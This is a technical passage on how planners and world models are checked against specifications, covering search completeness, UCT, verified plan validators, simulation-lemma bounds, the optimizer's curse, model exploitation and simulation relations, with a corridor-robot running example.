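The search is also complete for plans of up to $D$ moves. If a solution within that limit exists, the list always contains some initial part of it until the search returns a plan. The list starts with the empty part, and whenever step 3 removes one part, step 4 adds the next longer one. The list therefore cannot become empty before the search returns a plan. Because new pairs go to the end of the list, shorter plans come off before longer ones, so the returned plan has the fewest possible moves. If plans are ranked by something other than their number of moves, the returned plan may not be the best one.

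The proof assumes only that $f$ gives the same result for the same input, so it applies equally to a hand-written table or a neural network, and to an accurate simulator or a very inaccurate one.

### A search that stops too early

Suppose a fence closes the shared cell for a week. Someone updates the simulator so that $\mathrm{Bad}$ contains every state in which the robot is in $c_3$. The designers had set $D=6$, which was more than enough for a corridor that takes 5 moves to cross.

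The search now examines 103 plans, including the empty one and many that move back and forth. The most successful plan reaches $d_6$, one move short of the destination, so the search returns "no plan". The soundness proof still holds, because the search has not returned a bad plan. But the bypass solves the problem in 7 moves, so the search is incomplete.

If the designers let the robot refuse an order only when no plan would work, it would break that rule even if its simulator made no errors, because it has shown only that no plan of up to 6 moves exists.

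The designers can choose a better limit from the specification. The battery allows at most 7 moves, so a search with $D=7$ is complete without qualification. In a model with no such resource, the designers can base the limit on the number of states, because a shortest plan never visits the same state twice. The robot's 12 positions and 9 levels of charge make 108 states, so 107 moves would always be enough. For large models this limit is usually far too high to be practical.

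### Actions with uncertain results

So far each action has had a single predicted result. When an action can have several, an engineer has to decide which of them a correct plan must handle. *On Plans With Loops and Noise* (Belle, 2018) addresses this question for plans that contain loops. In its running example, an agent has to fell a tree of unknown thickness. The agent's plan is to chop, check whether the tree is still standing, and repeat until it is down.

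Belle's main definition requires that, for every starting situation the agent considers possible, some run of the plan reaches the goal. If a chop has no effect 10% of the time, the plan is still correct by this definition, since the chops might all succeed. A plan that can reach the goal is certain to finish when each action has only one possible result, but not necessarily when results are uncertain, so Belle states termination as a separate condition.

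Belle then adds the possibility that the tree is metal and chopping does nothing. If the agent gives this a probability of 0.2, the plan fails the main definition, because no run of it fells a metal tree. The plan passes a weaker definition, which requires only that the starting situations that allow success have a total probability of at least 0.7. He doubts that any one definition is preferable in general.

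Taking the corridor is a correct plan for the robot if one successful run is enough, since people might keep out of the way. But the robot's safety rule requires every possible run to succeed, and by that standard the plan is incorrect.

### What changes with sampled rollouts

Many planners sample rollouts, and if the simulator is random, the sample covers only some of the possible futures. Suppose the simulator correctly puts someone in the shared cell on 2% of arrivals. The chance that 30 rollouts of the corridor plan include no such arrival is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. The planner would need 149 rollouts to have a 95% chance of including at least one. An engineer can therefore prove at most a statistical form of soundness, in which a returned plan meets the requirement with some stated probability.

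If the simulator is deterministic and the planner samples candidate plans instead, the planner can easily stay sound by simulating a plan once before returning it. But it loses completeness, because its samples can miss a plan that works. In the building with the fence, a rollout that chooses each move at random has a 1 in 128 chance of following the bypass to the end, so a planner that tries 30 such rollouts misses the bypass about 79% of the time.

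The best-known version of Monte Carlo tree search is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. At a state that it has visited $N$ times, UCT picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\bar r_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the average score of the rollouts that took $a$, $n_a$ is the number of those rollouts, and $c$ is a constant. The square root is large for actions that UCT has tried rarely, so it never gives up on an action for good. For problems with a finite horizon and bounded scores, and with a suitable $c$, the guarantee is that

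$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\Pr\big(\text{after } n \text{ rollouts, UCT picks a best first action in } M\big)=1$$

This amounts to optimality in the limit, again relative to $M$, but it places no constraint on the first billion rollouts. Suppose a rollout scores 1 if the robot reaches its destination and 0 otherwise. Until a rollout succeeds, every average score is zero, and UCT can only spread its rollouts roughly evenly. If the bypass took 37 moves and the battery allowed it, a random rollout would have about a 1 in 137 billion chance of getting through. Rewarding closeness to the destination would give the search more guidance, but in this building it might first lead the search into the blocked corridor.

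UCT also returns an action whenever it is stopped, even if no rollout has succeeded, whereas the depth-limited search returns "no plan" when it finds none. A designer who allows UCT 1,000 rollouts per decision gets a move each time but can't tell from the guarantee whether 1,000 was enough.

### Accurate models and consistent agents

The properties so far concern a planner and a model. *Formalizing Properties of Agents* (Goodwin, 1993), a Carnegie Mellon University report, extends the analysis to an agent acting in an environment. Goodwin wrote his definitions in Z, the notation Luck and d'Inverno also used. He judges success only by observable behaviour. For example, an observer cannot tell whether an agent has succeeded in finding out if it is raining, but can tell whether it opens its umbrella in the rain.

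Goodwin calls an agent that plans with an internal model "deliberative". The model has one part for how the world responds to commands and another for what the sensors report. He defines the following properties:

- A *successful* agent accomplishes the task from every possible initial state.
- A *predictive* agent has an exact model of how the world responds. It predicts every result that could occur and none that could not.
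- An *interpretive* agent has an equally exact model of its sensors.
- A *rational* agent changes its plan only if it predicts that the new plan will succeed from every initial state from which the old one would, and possibly from more.
- A *sound* agent is predictive, interpretive and rational. (This is a different property from the soundness of a planner.)

Rationality does not depend on the accuracy of the model. The corridor robot with no people in its simulator is rational, since it adopts a plan that it predicts will succeed. It isn't predictive, because people can do things that its simulator leaves out. Goodwin's definitions do not cover a faulty objective, such as a score that counts only moves, because he requires the task in the agent's memory to be the real one.

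Goodwin gives several reasons why a sound agent can still fail. Its motors or sensors may not be up to the task. It may be able to tell a good plan from a bad one but be unable to generate a good one, or it may find one only after the deadline. For example, the robot that searches up to 6 moves in the building with the fence never considers the bypass, even if its simulator is exact and it judges each plan correctly.

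The formal definition of rationality also has a loophole. It restricts only changes of plan, so an agent that never changes its plan counts as rational, even if it predicts that the plan will fail. Goodwin's informal definition would exclude such an agent, because it requires a rational agent to choose commands that it predicts will achieve its goals.

The sound agent does succeed if it also settles, in time, on a plan that it predicts will succeed from every possible initial state, and carries it out. Its predictions include everything that can really happen, so the real run is among the runs it predicted, all of which succeed. This argument uses only half of what "predictive" requires, that the simulator include every possible event. Including impossible events as well may make the robot too cautious, but omitting a possible one can let it fail. For this purpose, a simulator in which people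 might appear anywhere is better than one in which they never appear.

### Planning under assumptions

A planner that had to allow for every conceivable event would rarely find a plan. Instead, engineers can state which environments the plan has to cope with. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, treat the problem as a game. The agent's strategy $\sigma_{\mathrm{ag}}$ chooses each action from the states so far, and the environment's strategy $\sigma_{\mathrm{env}}$ chooses each state from the actions so far. The two strategies together produce a single trace. An assumption is a set $\Omega$ of environment strategies, and a goal is a set $\Gamma$ of traces. The agent's strategy solves the problem if

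$$\forall \sigma_{\mathrm{env}}\in\Omega:\ \mathrm{trace}(\sigma_{\mathrm{ag}},\sigma_{\mathrm{env}})\in\Gamma$$

If the assumption and the goal are temporal formulas, a solution exists exactly when the environment has no strategy that satisfies the assumption and defeats the goal whatever the agent does. Suppose the bypass is closed, the shared cell is open again, and people may step into it at any time. The environment can then satisfy the assumption and defeat the goal by putting someone in the cell just as the robot arrives, so the robot has no winning strategy. Once the bypass reopens, the environment can no longer defeat the goal this way.

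The set $\Omega$ must contain at least one strategy. If it were empty, every agent strategy would satisfy the condition above for every goal, because there would be no environment in which the strategy could fail. For example, a robot that drove in circles would count as solving the delivery problem.

An engineer can easily write an empty assumption by mistake. Aminof and colleagues interpret a formula as the set of environment strategies that make it true *whatever the agent does*. Suppose the engineer assumes that the robot recharges before each order. Some runs satisfy this assumption, so it is not contradictory, and the consistency check that Zave and Jackson ask for might not catch it. But if recharging is the robot's own choice, no environment can guarantee it, so $\Omega$ is empty. Recharging belongs instead in the specification of what the machine must do.

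The mistake matters in practice if a planner works from the formula "if the assumption is true, then the goal is achieved". The robot can make this formula true without delivering anything by skipping the charger, since the assumption is then false. A model of the robot's moves needs similar care, because it can guarantee a particular next state only as long as the robot takes available actions, and no environment can force the robot to do so.

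For legitimate assumptions, Aminof and colleagues prove that some strategy solves the problem if and only if some strategy guarantees the "if... then" formula. Planning software can therefore use existing methods to search for a strategy that guarantees the formula. A strategy that solves the problem may still violate the formula on a trace that no permitted environment would produce. When assumptions and goals are written in temporal logic, the worst-case search time is doubly exponential in the length of the formulas, and checking that an assumption is legitimate is just as hard. For a fixed assumption and goal, the worst-case search time is exponential in the size of the model's description.

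### Machine-checked validators and planners

A proof that an algorithm is correct does not show that a program implements it correctly. Practical planners are hard to verify because they are large and heavily optimised. An alternative is to leave the planner unverified and check its plans with a validator, a much smaller program that only has to follow each plan step by step.

Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, built what they believed was the first formally verified plan validator. It reads problems in PDDL, the standard language in which planning researchers describe actions and goals. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program in which people write definitions and proofs while a small kernel checks every inference. They first defined a valid plan in abstract mathematics, then proved that efficient code gives the same answers.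 The final theorem states that

$$\texttt{check\_plan}(P,\pi)\ \text{accepts} \iff P \text{ is well-formed and } \pi \text{ is a valid plan for } P$$

The validator thus accepts a plan if and only if it is valid, provided that the problem is well-formed. The theorem covers a fragment of PDDL without durations, but not the parser or the command-line interface. It also relies on the definition of a valid plan, which people have to check by reading it. That definition takes 50 lines, compared with 163 and 224 lines for the equivalent code in two earlier validators. Abdulaziz and Lammich also proved several sanity checks, for example that carrying out a well-typed plan never produces a malformed state.

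The exercise revealed mistakes in two earlier validators, VAL and INVAL. VAL could accept a wrong plan because it treated "P holds of OA and OB" and "P holds of O and AOB" as the same fact, apparently by running the names together. It also sometimes rejected valid plans. INVAL could run forever on problems whose types referred to each other in a circle. None of these bugs had shown up on the standard competition problems. The verified validator was about as fast as VAL and much faster than INVAL.

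None of this helps if the PDDL file is wrong. If the file leaves out people, the verified validator will correctly accept the 5-move corridor plan.

Later work extended the method. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2020), in *AI Planning Languages Semantics*, archived the formalisation together with a verified checker for the language that the planner Fast Downward uses. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, verified a validator for plans whose actions take time.

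A validator can establish soundness one plan at a time, but it has nothing to check when a planner returns "no plan". *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) verified a translation of planning problems into logical formulas, which a general-purpose solver can test, and compared an existing planner of the same type against it. The existing planner sometimes wrongly reported that a problem had no solution of a certain length. This error has the same effect as the robot's 6-move limit, but it was unintentional.

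A planner can make such claims checkable by producing a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a smaller program can verify. These certificates are harder to handle than plans because they can be exponentially long in the worst case. Reservoir's *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* is a code package that checks them for classical planning, where actions have no duration. It was written and verified in Lean 4, another proof assistant.

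*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) deals with actions that take time. The paper's program translates the planning problem into a network of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. An unverified model checker searches the network for a way to reach the goal, and if it finds none, a verified program checks its certificate that the goal is unreachable. The central theorem is that every valid plan corresponds to a run of the network that reaches the goal, so if no run does, there is no plan. The network may also have runs that reach the goal but match no valid plan, because the translation checks conditions on numbers only at the start and end of an action. These extra runs can prevent the system from recognising an unsolvable problem, but they can't make it declare a solvable one unsolvable.

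Wang and Abdulaziz list what they trust without proof: the PDDL parser, the program that fills in the actions with particular objects, Isabelle's kernel, its code generator, and the compiler and hardware. They leave out the model checker because the certificate checker would reject the certificate if the model checker made a mistake. Their theorem also assumes that conditions involve only whole numbers and that no action overlaps with another instance of itself.

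The verified system proved that 75 of 397 unsolvable benchmark problems have no solution, with half an hour and 48 GB of memory for each. Five unverified alternatives proved between 2 and 146. In the benchmarks closest to the corridor robot, battery-powered robots carry pallets to places where the pallets need treatment. The verified system succeeded on 68 of the 240 problems in one version and none of the 128 in the other. In the second version, the robots have more charge relative to the amount that moving uses, so there are more possible plans. The best unverified tool succeeded on 134 of the 368 problems across both versions by reasoning about the battery level directly, without listing the states.

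The formalisation runs to about 43,000 lines. Wang and Abdulaziz report that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produced more than 99% of the 15,800 lines that deal with numbers. Isabelle's kernel checks those proofs as strictly as human-written ones, but it cannot check whether the definitions describe planning correctly, so someone still has to read them.

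## When success in the simulator carries over to the world

A sound planner returns only plans that work in its model. To conclude that a plan will also work in the building, we need to know how closely the model matches the building. The specification can state this in an accuracy clause, a domain assumption about the simulator.

### From simulated success to real success

Under the corridor robot's domain assumptions so far, every move succeeds. Suppose instead that its wheels sometimes slip, and that a slip uses 1 unit of charge and leaves the robot where it was. The bypass takes 7 moves and the robot must arrive with at least 1 of its 8 units, so a single slip makes the delivery fail.

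Each move now has a probability distribution over next states. Let $T(s,a)$ be the real distribution and $\hat T(s,a)$ the simulator's. A common measure of the difference between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is their total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|=\max_E |P(E)-Q(E)|$$

The right-hand side is the total variation between $P$ and $Q$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event $E$. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no possible outcome in common. If the robot slips on 2% of its moves in the world and 1% in the simulator, the total variation is $\tfrac12(0.01+0.01)=0.01$.

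The accuracy clause sets a limit $e$ on this difference:

$$K_5:\quad \mathrm{TV}\big(T(s,a),\hat T(s,a)\big)\le e\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

Now take a fixed policy, a rule that chooses each action from what has happened so far. Let $\hat p$ be the probability that it meets the requirement over $H$ steps in the simulator, and $p$ the probability that it does so in the world. The clause implies that

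$$|p-\hat p|\;\le\; 1-(1-e)^H\;\le\; He$$

This follows from comparing a real run with a simulated run that starts in the same state. While the runs agree, the policy chooses the same action in both. The two distributions over the next state share at least $1-e$ of their probability, so we can draw the two next states jointly, each from its correct distribution, and have them be equal with probability at least $1-e$. The runs then agree for all $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^H$, which is at least $1-He$. Runs that agree throughout either both meet the requirement or both break it, so only runs that diverge can make $p$ and $\hat p$ differ.

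The bypass succeeds with probability $0.99^7\approx 0.932$ in the simulator and $0.98^7\approx 0.868$ in the real building. The gap is 0.064, within the bound of $7\times 0.01=0.07$. But if the robot must succeed on at least 90% of its trips, the bypass meets that requirement only in the simulator. A planner that is sound relative to its model can therefore return a plan that fails the requirement when the simulator is wrong by one percentage point per move.

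The engineers can allow for this by accepting a plan only if $\hat p\ge 0.9+He$. With $e=0.01$, the bypass would need a predicted success rate of 0.97, so they would reject it. Alternatively, they could improve the simulator until $e$ is at most about 0.0045, which would make a prediction of 0.932 good enough. Either way, they have to support the value of $e$ with measurements of the real robot, because no proof about the planner can establish it.

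When the error varies from step to step, the bound uses the sum of the errors instead of $He$. The original simulator had no people in it, so it effectively predicted that the shared cell is always empty. If someone is there on 2% of the robot's arrivals, the only error that matters for safety is 0.02, on the third move of the corridor route. If someone stands there all day, the error on that move is 1, and the bound rules out no outcome.

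### The simulation lemma

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a more general result in 2002, known as the simulation lemma, while studying how a learning system can explore efficiently. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, restate it and improve on it. The lemma concerns a system that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, with a discount factor $\gamma<1$ that makes later rewards count for less. Let $V$ be the total discounted reward that a policy can expect in the world, $\hat V$ the total that the simulator predicts, and $\epsilon_R$ the largest error in the predicted reward for a single step. Then

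$$|V-\hat V|\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

(Lobel and Parr do not halve the sum of differences, so their measure of transition error is twice $e$.) The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as an effective horizon (100 steps when $\gamma=0.99$). Its square appears because a wrong prediction about one state affects every reward after it. Without discounting, the two distributions may differ by as much as $te$ after $t$ moves, and summing this over the rewards at steps 0 to $H-1$ gives $eH(H-1)/2$. The robot's delivery counts only once, at the end of the run, so its bound grows with $H$ rather than $H^2$.

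For long horizons the lemma often gives no information. If $\gamma=0.99$ and $e=0.02$, no policy can earn more than 100, yet the lemma allows an error of 198. As Lobel and Parr explain, the usual proof lets the simulator misplace a further $e$ of the probability at each step, until it has misplaced more than there is. They keep track of the probability that the two distributions still share, as the side-by-side argument above does. When the predicted rewards are exact, this gives

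$$|V-\hat V|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

which comes to about 66 in the same example. They also construct two models that differ by exactly this amount, so no better bound is possible from $e$ and $\gamma$ alone.

These results hold for any policy, including the one the planner picks. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the simulator falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the bound for a single policy. The factor of two arises because the simulator's estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the truly best one. For 7-move plans and $e=0.01$, the chosen policy's probability of success is at most 0.14 below that of the truly best policy.

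### Why average accuracy is not enough

The accuracy clause covers every state and action, which is a demanding requirement for a learned simulator. Developers usually train such a simulator to reduce its average error on recorded data and report that average. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, object that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

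Suppose the robot's simulator is wrong about every move into the shared cell and right about all others. If moves into the shared cell make up 1% of the recorded moves, the simulator's average error on the data is 0.01. But the corridor plan includes one such move on every trip, so the simulator is wrong about every trip. Dann and colleagues express the problem with a coverage constant $\kappa$, the largest ratio of how often a policy visits a state and action to how often that pair appears in the data. The simulator's average error under the policy can be up to $\kappa$ times its average error on the data. Here one in five of the plan's moves enters the shared cell, 20 times the rate in the data, so an average error of 0.01 becomes 0.2 per move, or 1 per trip. If the data contain no such moves, $\kappa$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

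A version of the simulation lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the total variation over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. An engineer can list these states and actions from rollouts and then measure how the real robot behaves in them. The measurements have to be made after the planner has chosen a plan, because a different plan may lead to states and actions that nobody has measured.

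Even if the simulator's errors are random and favour no plan, choosing the plan with the best score produces a bias, because that plan's score tends to be too high. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the simulator scores each with an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The average error is zero, but the planner picks the plan with the largest error in its favour, which is about 2.5 standard deviations on average. With 10 plans it would be about 1.5, and with 1,000 about 3.2, so comparing more plans increases the overstatement.

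Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected value of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the expected values. When the plans really differ in quality, choosing the best-looking one also brings a real benefit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for both effects:

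$$\text{overstatement}=(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K\qquad\qquad \text{real gain}=h^2\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between plans, and $\kappa_K$ (unrelated to the coverage constant) is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. If real differences and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 plans is actually about 1.8 better than average, and its score is too high by another 1.8. That plan is still the right one to choose, but its score should not be used as an estimate of its real performance.

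More rollouts reduce sampling error, but not error from a wrong simulator. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate and calibrated on data from randomly assigned treatments, and the analyst evaluates decisions on data held back from training. The treatment the model rates best still has a real benefit of zero, because the optimisation moves to a region where the model is much less accurate than it was on the data.

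Clause $K_5$ prevents this, since no plan's prediction can then be wrong by more than $He$, however many plans the planner compares. Developers can rarely show that such a clause is true of a learned simulator. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) proposes a test as a substitute. The test subtracts an allowance for model error and thin data from the planner's predicted advantage over a simple alternative, such as always taking the same action. It certifies the model for planning only if, after this subtraction, no such alternative beats the planner by more than a set tolerance. Because the allowance is an estimate, the certificate is weaker than a proof.

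### Model exploitation

When a planner or learning algorithm finds behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong, researchers call it model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the possibility of exploitation as a reversal of preference. Write $J(\pi)$ for the real value of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its value in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

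$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi)$$

If someone is standing in the shared cell and the score includes a heavy penalty for collisions, the bypass is better in the real world, but the corridor scores higher in a simulator without people.

The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable. Suppose the planner can choose among policies that mix their actions in continuously varying proportions, and that neither the world nor the simulator gives every policy the same value. Then, if the two rank the policies differently in any way, they strictly reverse at least one pair. This remains true among policies that are close to optimal. The theorem sounds more alarming than it is, because the reversal may be tiny and the planner may never consider that pair of policies. The paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety, and also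 asks when the simulator can reverse a pair by more than a margin $\varepsilon$ on both sides. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, this cannot happen if the effective horizon is at most

$$\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/e}}{2}$$

For a margin of 1 and an error of 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold extends it only to 101.

Dann and colleagues tested how often exploitation matters in practice. They trained simulators on a million steps of experience in each of four control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart. They then trained a new policy entirely inside each simulator and tried it in the original task, which was itself a physics simulation standing in for the world. Policies trained in standard simulators failed to achieve meaningful performance in three of the four tasks. The team's own method uses a second network,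 a critic, to find where the simulator's predictions differ most from reality, and collects more data there. Policies trained in the resulting simulators came close to the best possible performance in all four tasks.

In another of their experiments, on a pendulum, the method raised the simulator's average error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut its error from 0.178 to 0.081 in the regions where the dynamics change sharply. A developer who compared only the averages would choose the wrong simulator. Similarly, *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) found that improvements in planning were more closely related to a decision-based measure than to prediction error.

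More optimisation can also turn a success into a failure. In one scene in *When More Planning Hurts* (2026), a planner that improved its plan four times reached a predicted cost of 19.7 and completed the task. With eight or twelve improvements, the predicted cost fell to 10.3, but the planner failed. All such reversals occurred in one of the eight groups of scenes, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but not that it is common.

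A failed plan does not reveal whether the planner searched badly or the simulator scored badly. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) separates the two by using tasks with a known solution. If the known solution scores better than every plan the planner tried, the planner missed it. If a plan it tried scores as well or better, the fault is in the scoring, which includes the simulator's predictions. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block into place, doubling the distance to the goal turned half of one world model's failures into scoring failures. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found that after a wide search, the top-scoring plan succeeded about as often as a plan picked at random from the finalists. The optimizer's curse predicts this, since the leading scores then differ mostly by error.

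Other results are more reassuring. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns, probably because its planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step, but it checked only one task. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner's predicted return was about 2 higher than its actual return when planning 10 steps ahead, and about 2.5 higher at 30 steps. These overestimates differed between planners by less than 0.25 at each planning length. The planner that relied only on the model's gradients, which might be expected to exploit errors more effectively, had the largest overestimates at 20 and 30 steps. A planner that combined gradients with random sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone did. The paper attributes the overestimates to the way it trained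 its estimate of future reward.

Simulators also predict fairly well how often a policy will succeed if it wasn't chosen by searching in the simulator. *PlayWorld* (2026) ran each of a range of robot policies 20 times in reality and 50 times in a world model, and the two sets of success rates correlated at 0.88. The errors may still be biased in one direction. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared world models with a detailed simulation over 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The baseline model tended to show the robot completing the task after a grasp that had in fact failed. Its predicted success rates were off by an average of 12.9 percentage points, which additional training reduced to 7.1. A planner that searched the baseline model for successful grasps would presumably find many of these false successes.

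A perfect simulator would not have prevented every failure. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested planners on 16 robot manipulation tasks. The planners looked five steps ahead and preferred plans that ended close to a target. Even when the test environment's own simulator replaced the learned model, making every prediction exact, success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. With the learned model, success at twenty steps was 40%. The planners failed because they scored plans by closeness to the target, while good plans sometimes have to move away from it first, for example to get the gripper into position. A network 81 times larger predicted better but could not guide the planner to more distant targets, whereas looking further ahead helped. An accuracy clause constrains only the transition function, so it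 does not prevent failures caused by a bad objective.

Looking further ahead can make planning less reliable when predictions degrade over time. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) tested how well a classifier could extract task-relevant information from the states a driving model predicted. Over 15 predicted steps, the classifier's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The planner's avoidance rate was 0% unless it received privileged information.

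### Simulation relations

The bound $He$ allows the simulator to be slightly wrong at every step. Engineers sometimes want a stronger guarantee, that everything that can happen in the world has a counterpart in the model. Computer scientists express this with a simulation relation, which is a relation between the states of two systems. Despite the name, engineers establish it by proof, not by running anything.

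Let the world have states $X$ and transition function $T$, and let the model have states $Z$ and transition function $F$, where both functions give sets of possible next states. Choose the facts that matter to the requirement, such as whether the robot is at the destination or shares a cell with a person. A relation $\rho$ between $X$ and $Z$ is a simulation relation if three conditions hold:

- $\rho$ relates every possible starting state of the world to some starting state of the model.
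- If $\rho$ relates $x$ to $z$, the two states agree on all the facts that matter.
- If $\rho$ relates $x$ to $z$, then for every action $a$ and every $x'\in T(x,a)$ there is a $z'\in F(z,a)$ such that $\rho$ relates $x'$ to $z'$.

In any real run of a fixed plan, the starting state has a counterpart in the model, and by the third condition each later state in turn has one too. The model therefore has a run that matches the real one on every fact that matters. If every run of the plan in the model meets the requirement, every real run does too.

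The corridor robot's original simulator does not meet the conditions, because its states do not record whether a person is in the shared cell. It meets them if only position and charge matter, so only the delivery half of the requirement carries over to the world. A simulator in which someone may enter or leave the shared cell at any step meets the conditions for both the delivery half and the safety half.

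The model may also contain events that never happen in reality, though these can make plans more cautious than necessary. A designer can therefore exaggerate dangers in a simulator on purpose and keep the guarantee, although every exaggeration would count as an error under total variation. A bisimulation removes the excess caution by also requiring every move in the model to have a counterpart in the world. If no fixed plan works in a bisimilar model, none works in the world.

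Neither relation requires the model to reproduce everything. Dann and colleagues give the example of an environment with a television showing static in the background. A model that omits the static would predict a camera's recording very poorly, but for any task in which the television is irrelevant, it is bisimilar to the original and gives every policy its correct value.

Exact agreement is too strict for quantities such as position. An approximate bisimulation requires related states to agree only within a distance $\eta$, and every move on either side must have a matching move that keeps the states related. If $\eta$ is 5 cm, the real robot stays within 5 cm of the path of a matching run in the model. A planner can then guarantee a safe distance from the walls by requiring an extra 5 cm in the simulator. Unlike $He$, this margin does not grow with the number of moves. It holds only if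 something in the real system prevents small errors from accumulating, such as a wheel controller that steers the robot back to the middle of the corridor.

Lobel and Parr mention bisimulation metrics, a related idea for systems with probabilities. These metrics combine errors in transitions and rewards into one number and can compare systems with entirely different states. Probabilities matter for the slipping robot because a simulation relation can hold when the model and the world both merely allow slips, but we can't use that relation to determine whether the bypass succeeds 93% or 87% of the time.

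Each run of a simulator produces one trace from one starting state, and a thousand runs that match reality do not rule out a mismatch on the next one. A simulation relation covers every state and action, but proving that it holds requires a mathematical description of both systems. Engineers can therefore prove only that the simulator corresponds to the domain assumptions $K$. They must still check by observation whether $K$ describes the building, and it is unclear whether anyone could write $K$ for a whole open environment such as a city.

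### Agents without an explicit simulator

Some agents have no separate simulator to compare with the world. A neural network may map a situation and a goal to an action, with no identifiable part that makes predictions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if such an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, others can extract an approximate model of its environment from its behaviour.

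The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent observes the state fully and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Its goals are sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as "reach this state next" or "reach that state eventually", and alternatives between such sequences. Its competence is a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1: for every goal of this kind, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Let $P$ be the real probability that an action in one state leads to another, and $\hat P$ the estimate that one can recover from the agent's choices. Then, for $n>1$,

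$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof gives a procedure for recovering $\hat P$ by offering the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For example, to estimate how often the corridor robot slips, one could ask it to attempt a move 100 times and finish with either at most $k$ slips or more than $k$, and to signal its choice with its first action. A competent agent chooses the likelier alternative. Repeating the question with different values of $k$ shows where its choice switches, which indicates the slip rate. The procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it doesn't require access to the network's internal workings.

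The guarantee becomes useful only for agents that can handle long sequences of sub-goals. With the real slip rate of 0.02 and an optimal agent ($\delta=0$) that can handle up to 8 sub-goals, roughly the length of a delivery, the bound is 0.075, nearly four times the slip rate. To bring the bound down to 0.01, the agent would have to handle 393 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, one can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from its policy, even if that policy is optimal. Many safety requirements concern rare events, but the paper points out that the relative error for such events can be very large, so agents need not learn about all of them.

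The experiments used agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Richens and colleagues suggest that people could use extracted models to check the plans of agents that work in environments nobody else understands well. An engineer could compare the extracted probabilities with the domain assumptions, or simulate a proposed plan in the extracted model and check the result against the requirement. But the engineer can't know how accurate the extracted model is without already knowing how reliably the agent achieves long goals in the real world, which is much of what the check was meant to find out.

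The corridor robot also falls outside the assumptions. It cannot see the shared cell from the bypass, people's habits change, and without a charger it can never return to a higher charge. To learn about people from the robot, an engineer would have to give it goals that mention them, but a delivery robot may accept only destinations as goals.

The theorem concerns the real probabilities, not the agent's beliefs about them. Richens and colleagues note that one can recover the beliefs by assuming that the agent chooses nearly optimally according to its own model. Knowing the beliefs would be more useful for diagnosis, because they could reveal that an agent expects the shared cell to be empty. But they would not reveal a faulty objective, such as a score that counts only moves.

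## Ways of checking a planner against its specification

To check whether a system conforms to its specification, engineers can examine every possible run of a simplified version of the system, run the system many times and have a program judge the results, or check each action just before the system takes it. These methods use different parts of the specification, and a pass means something different for each.

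### Model checking

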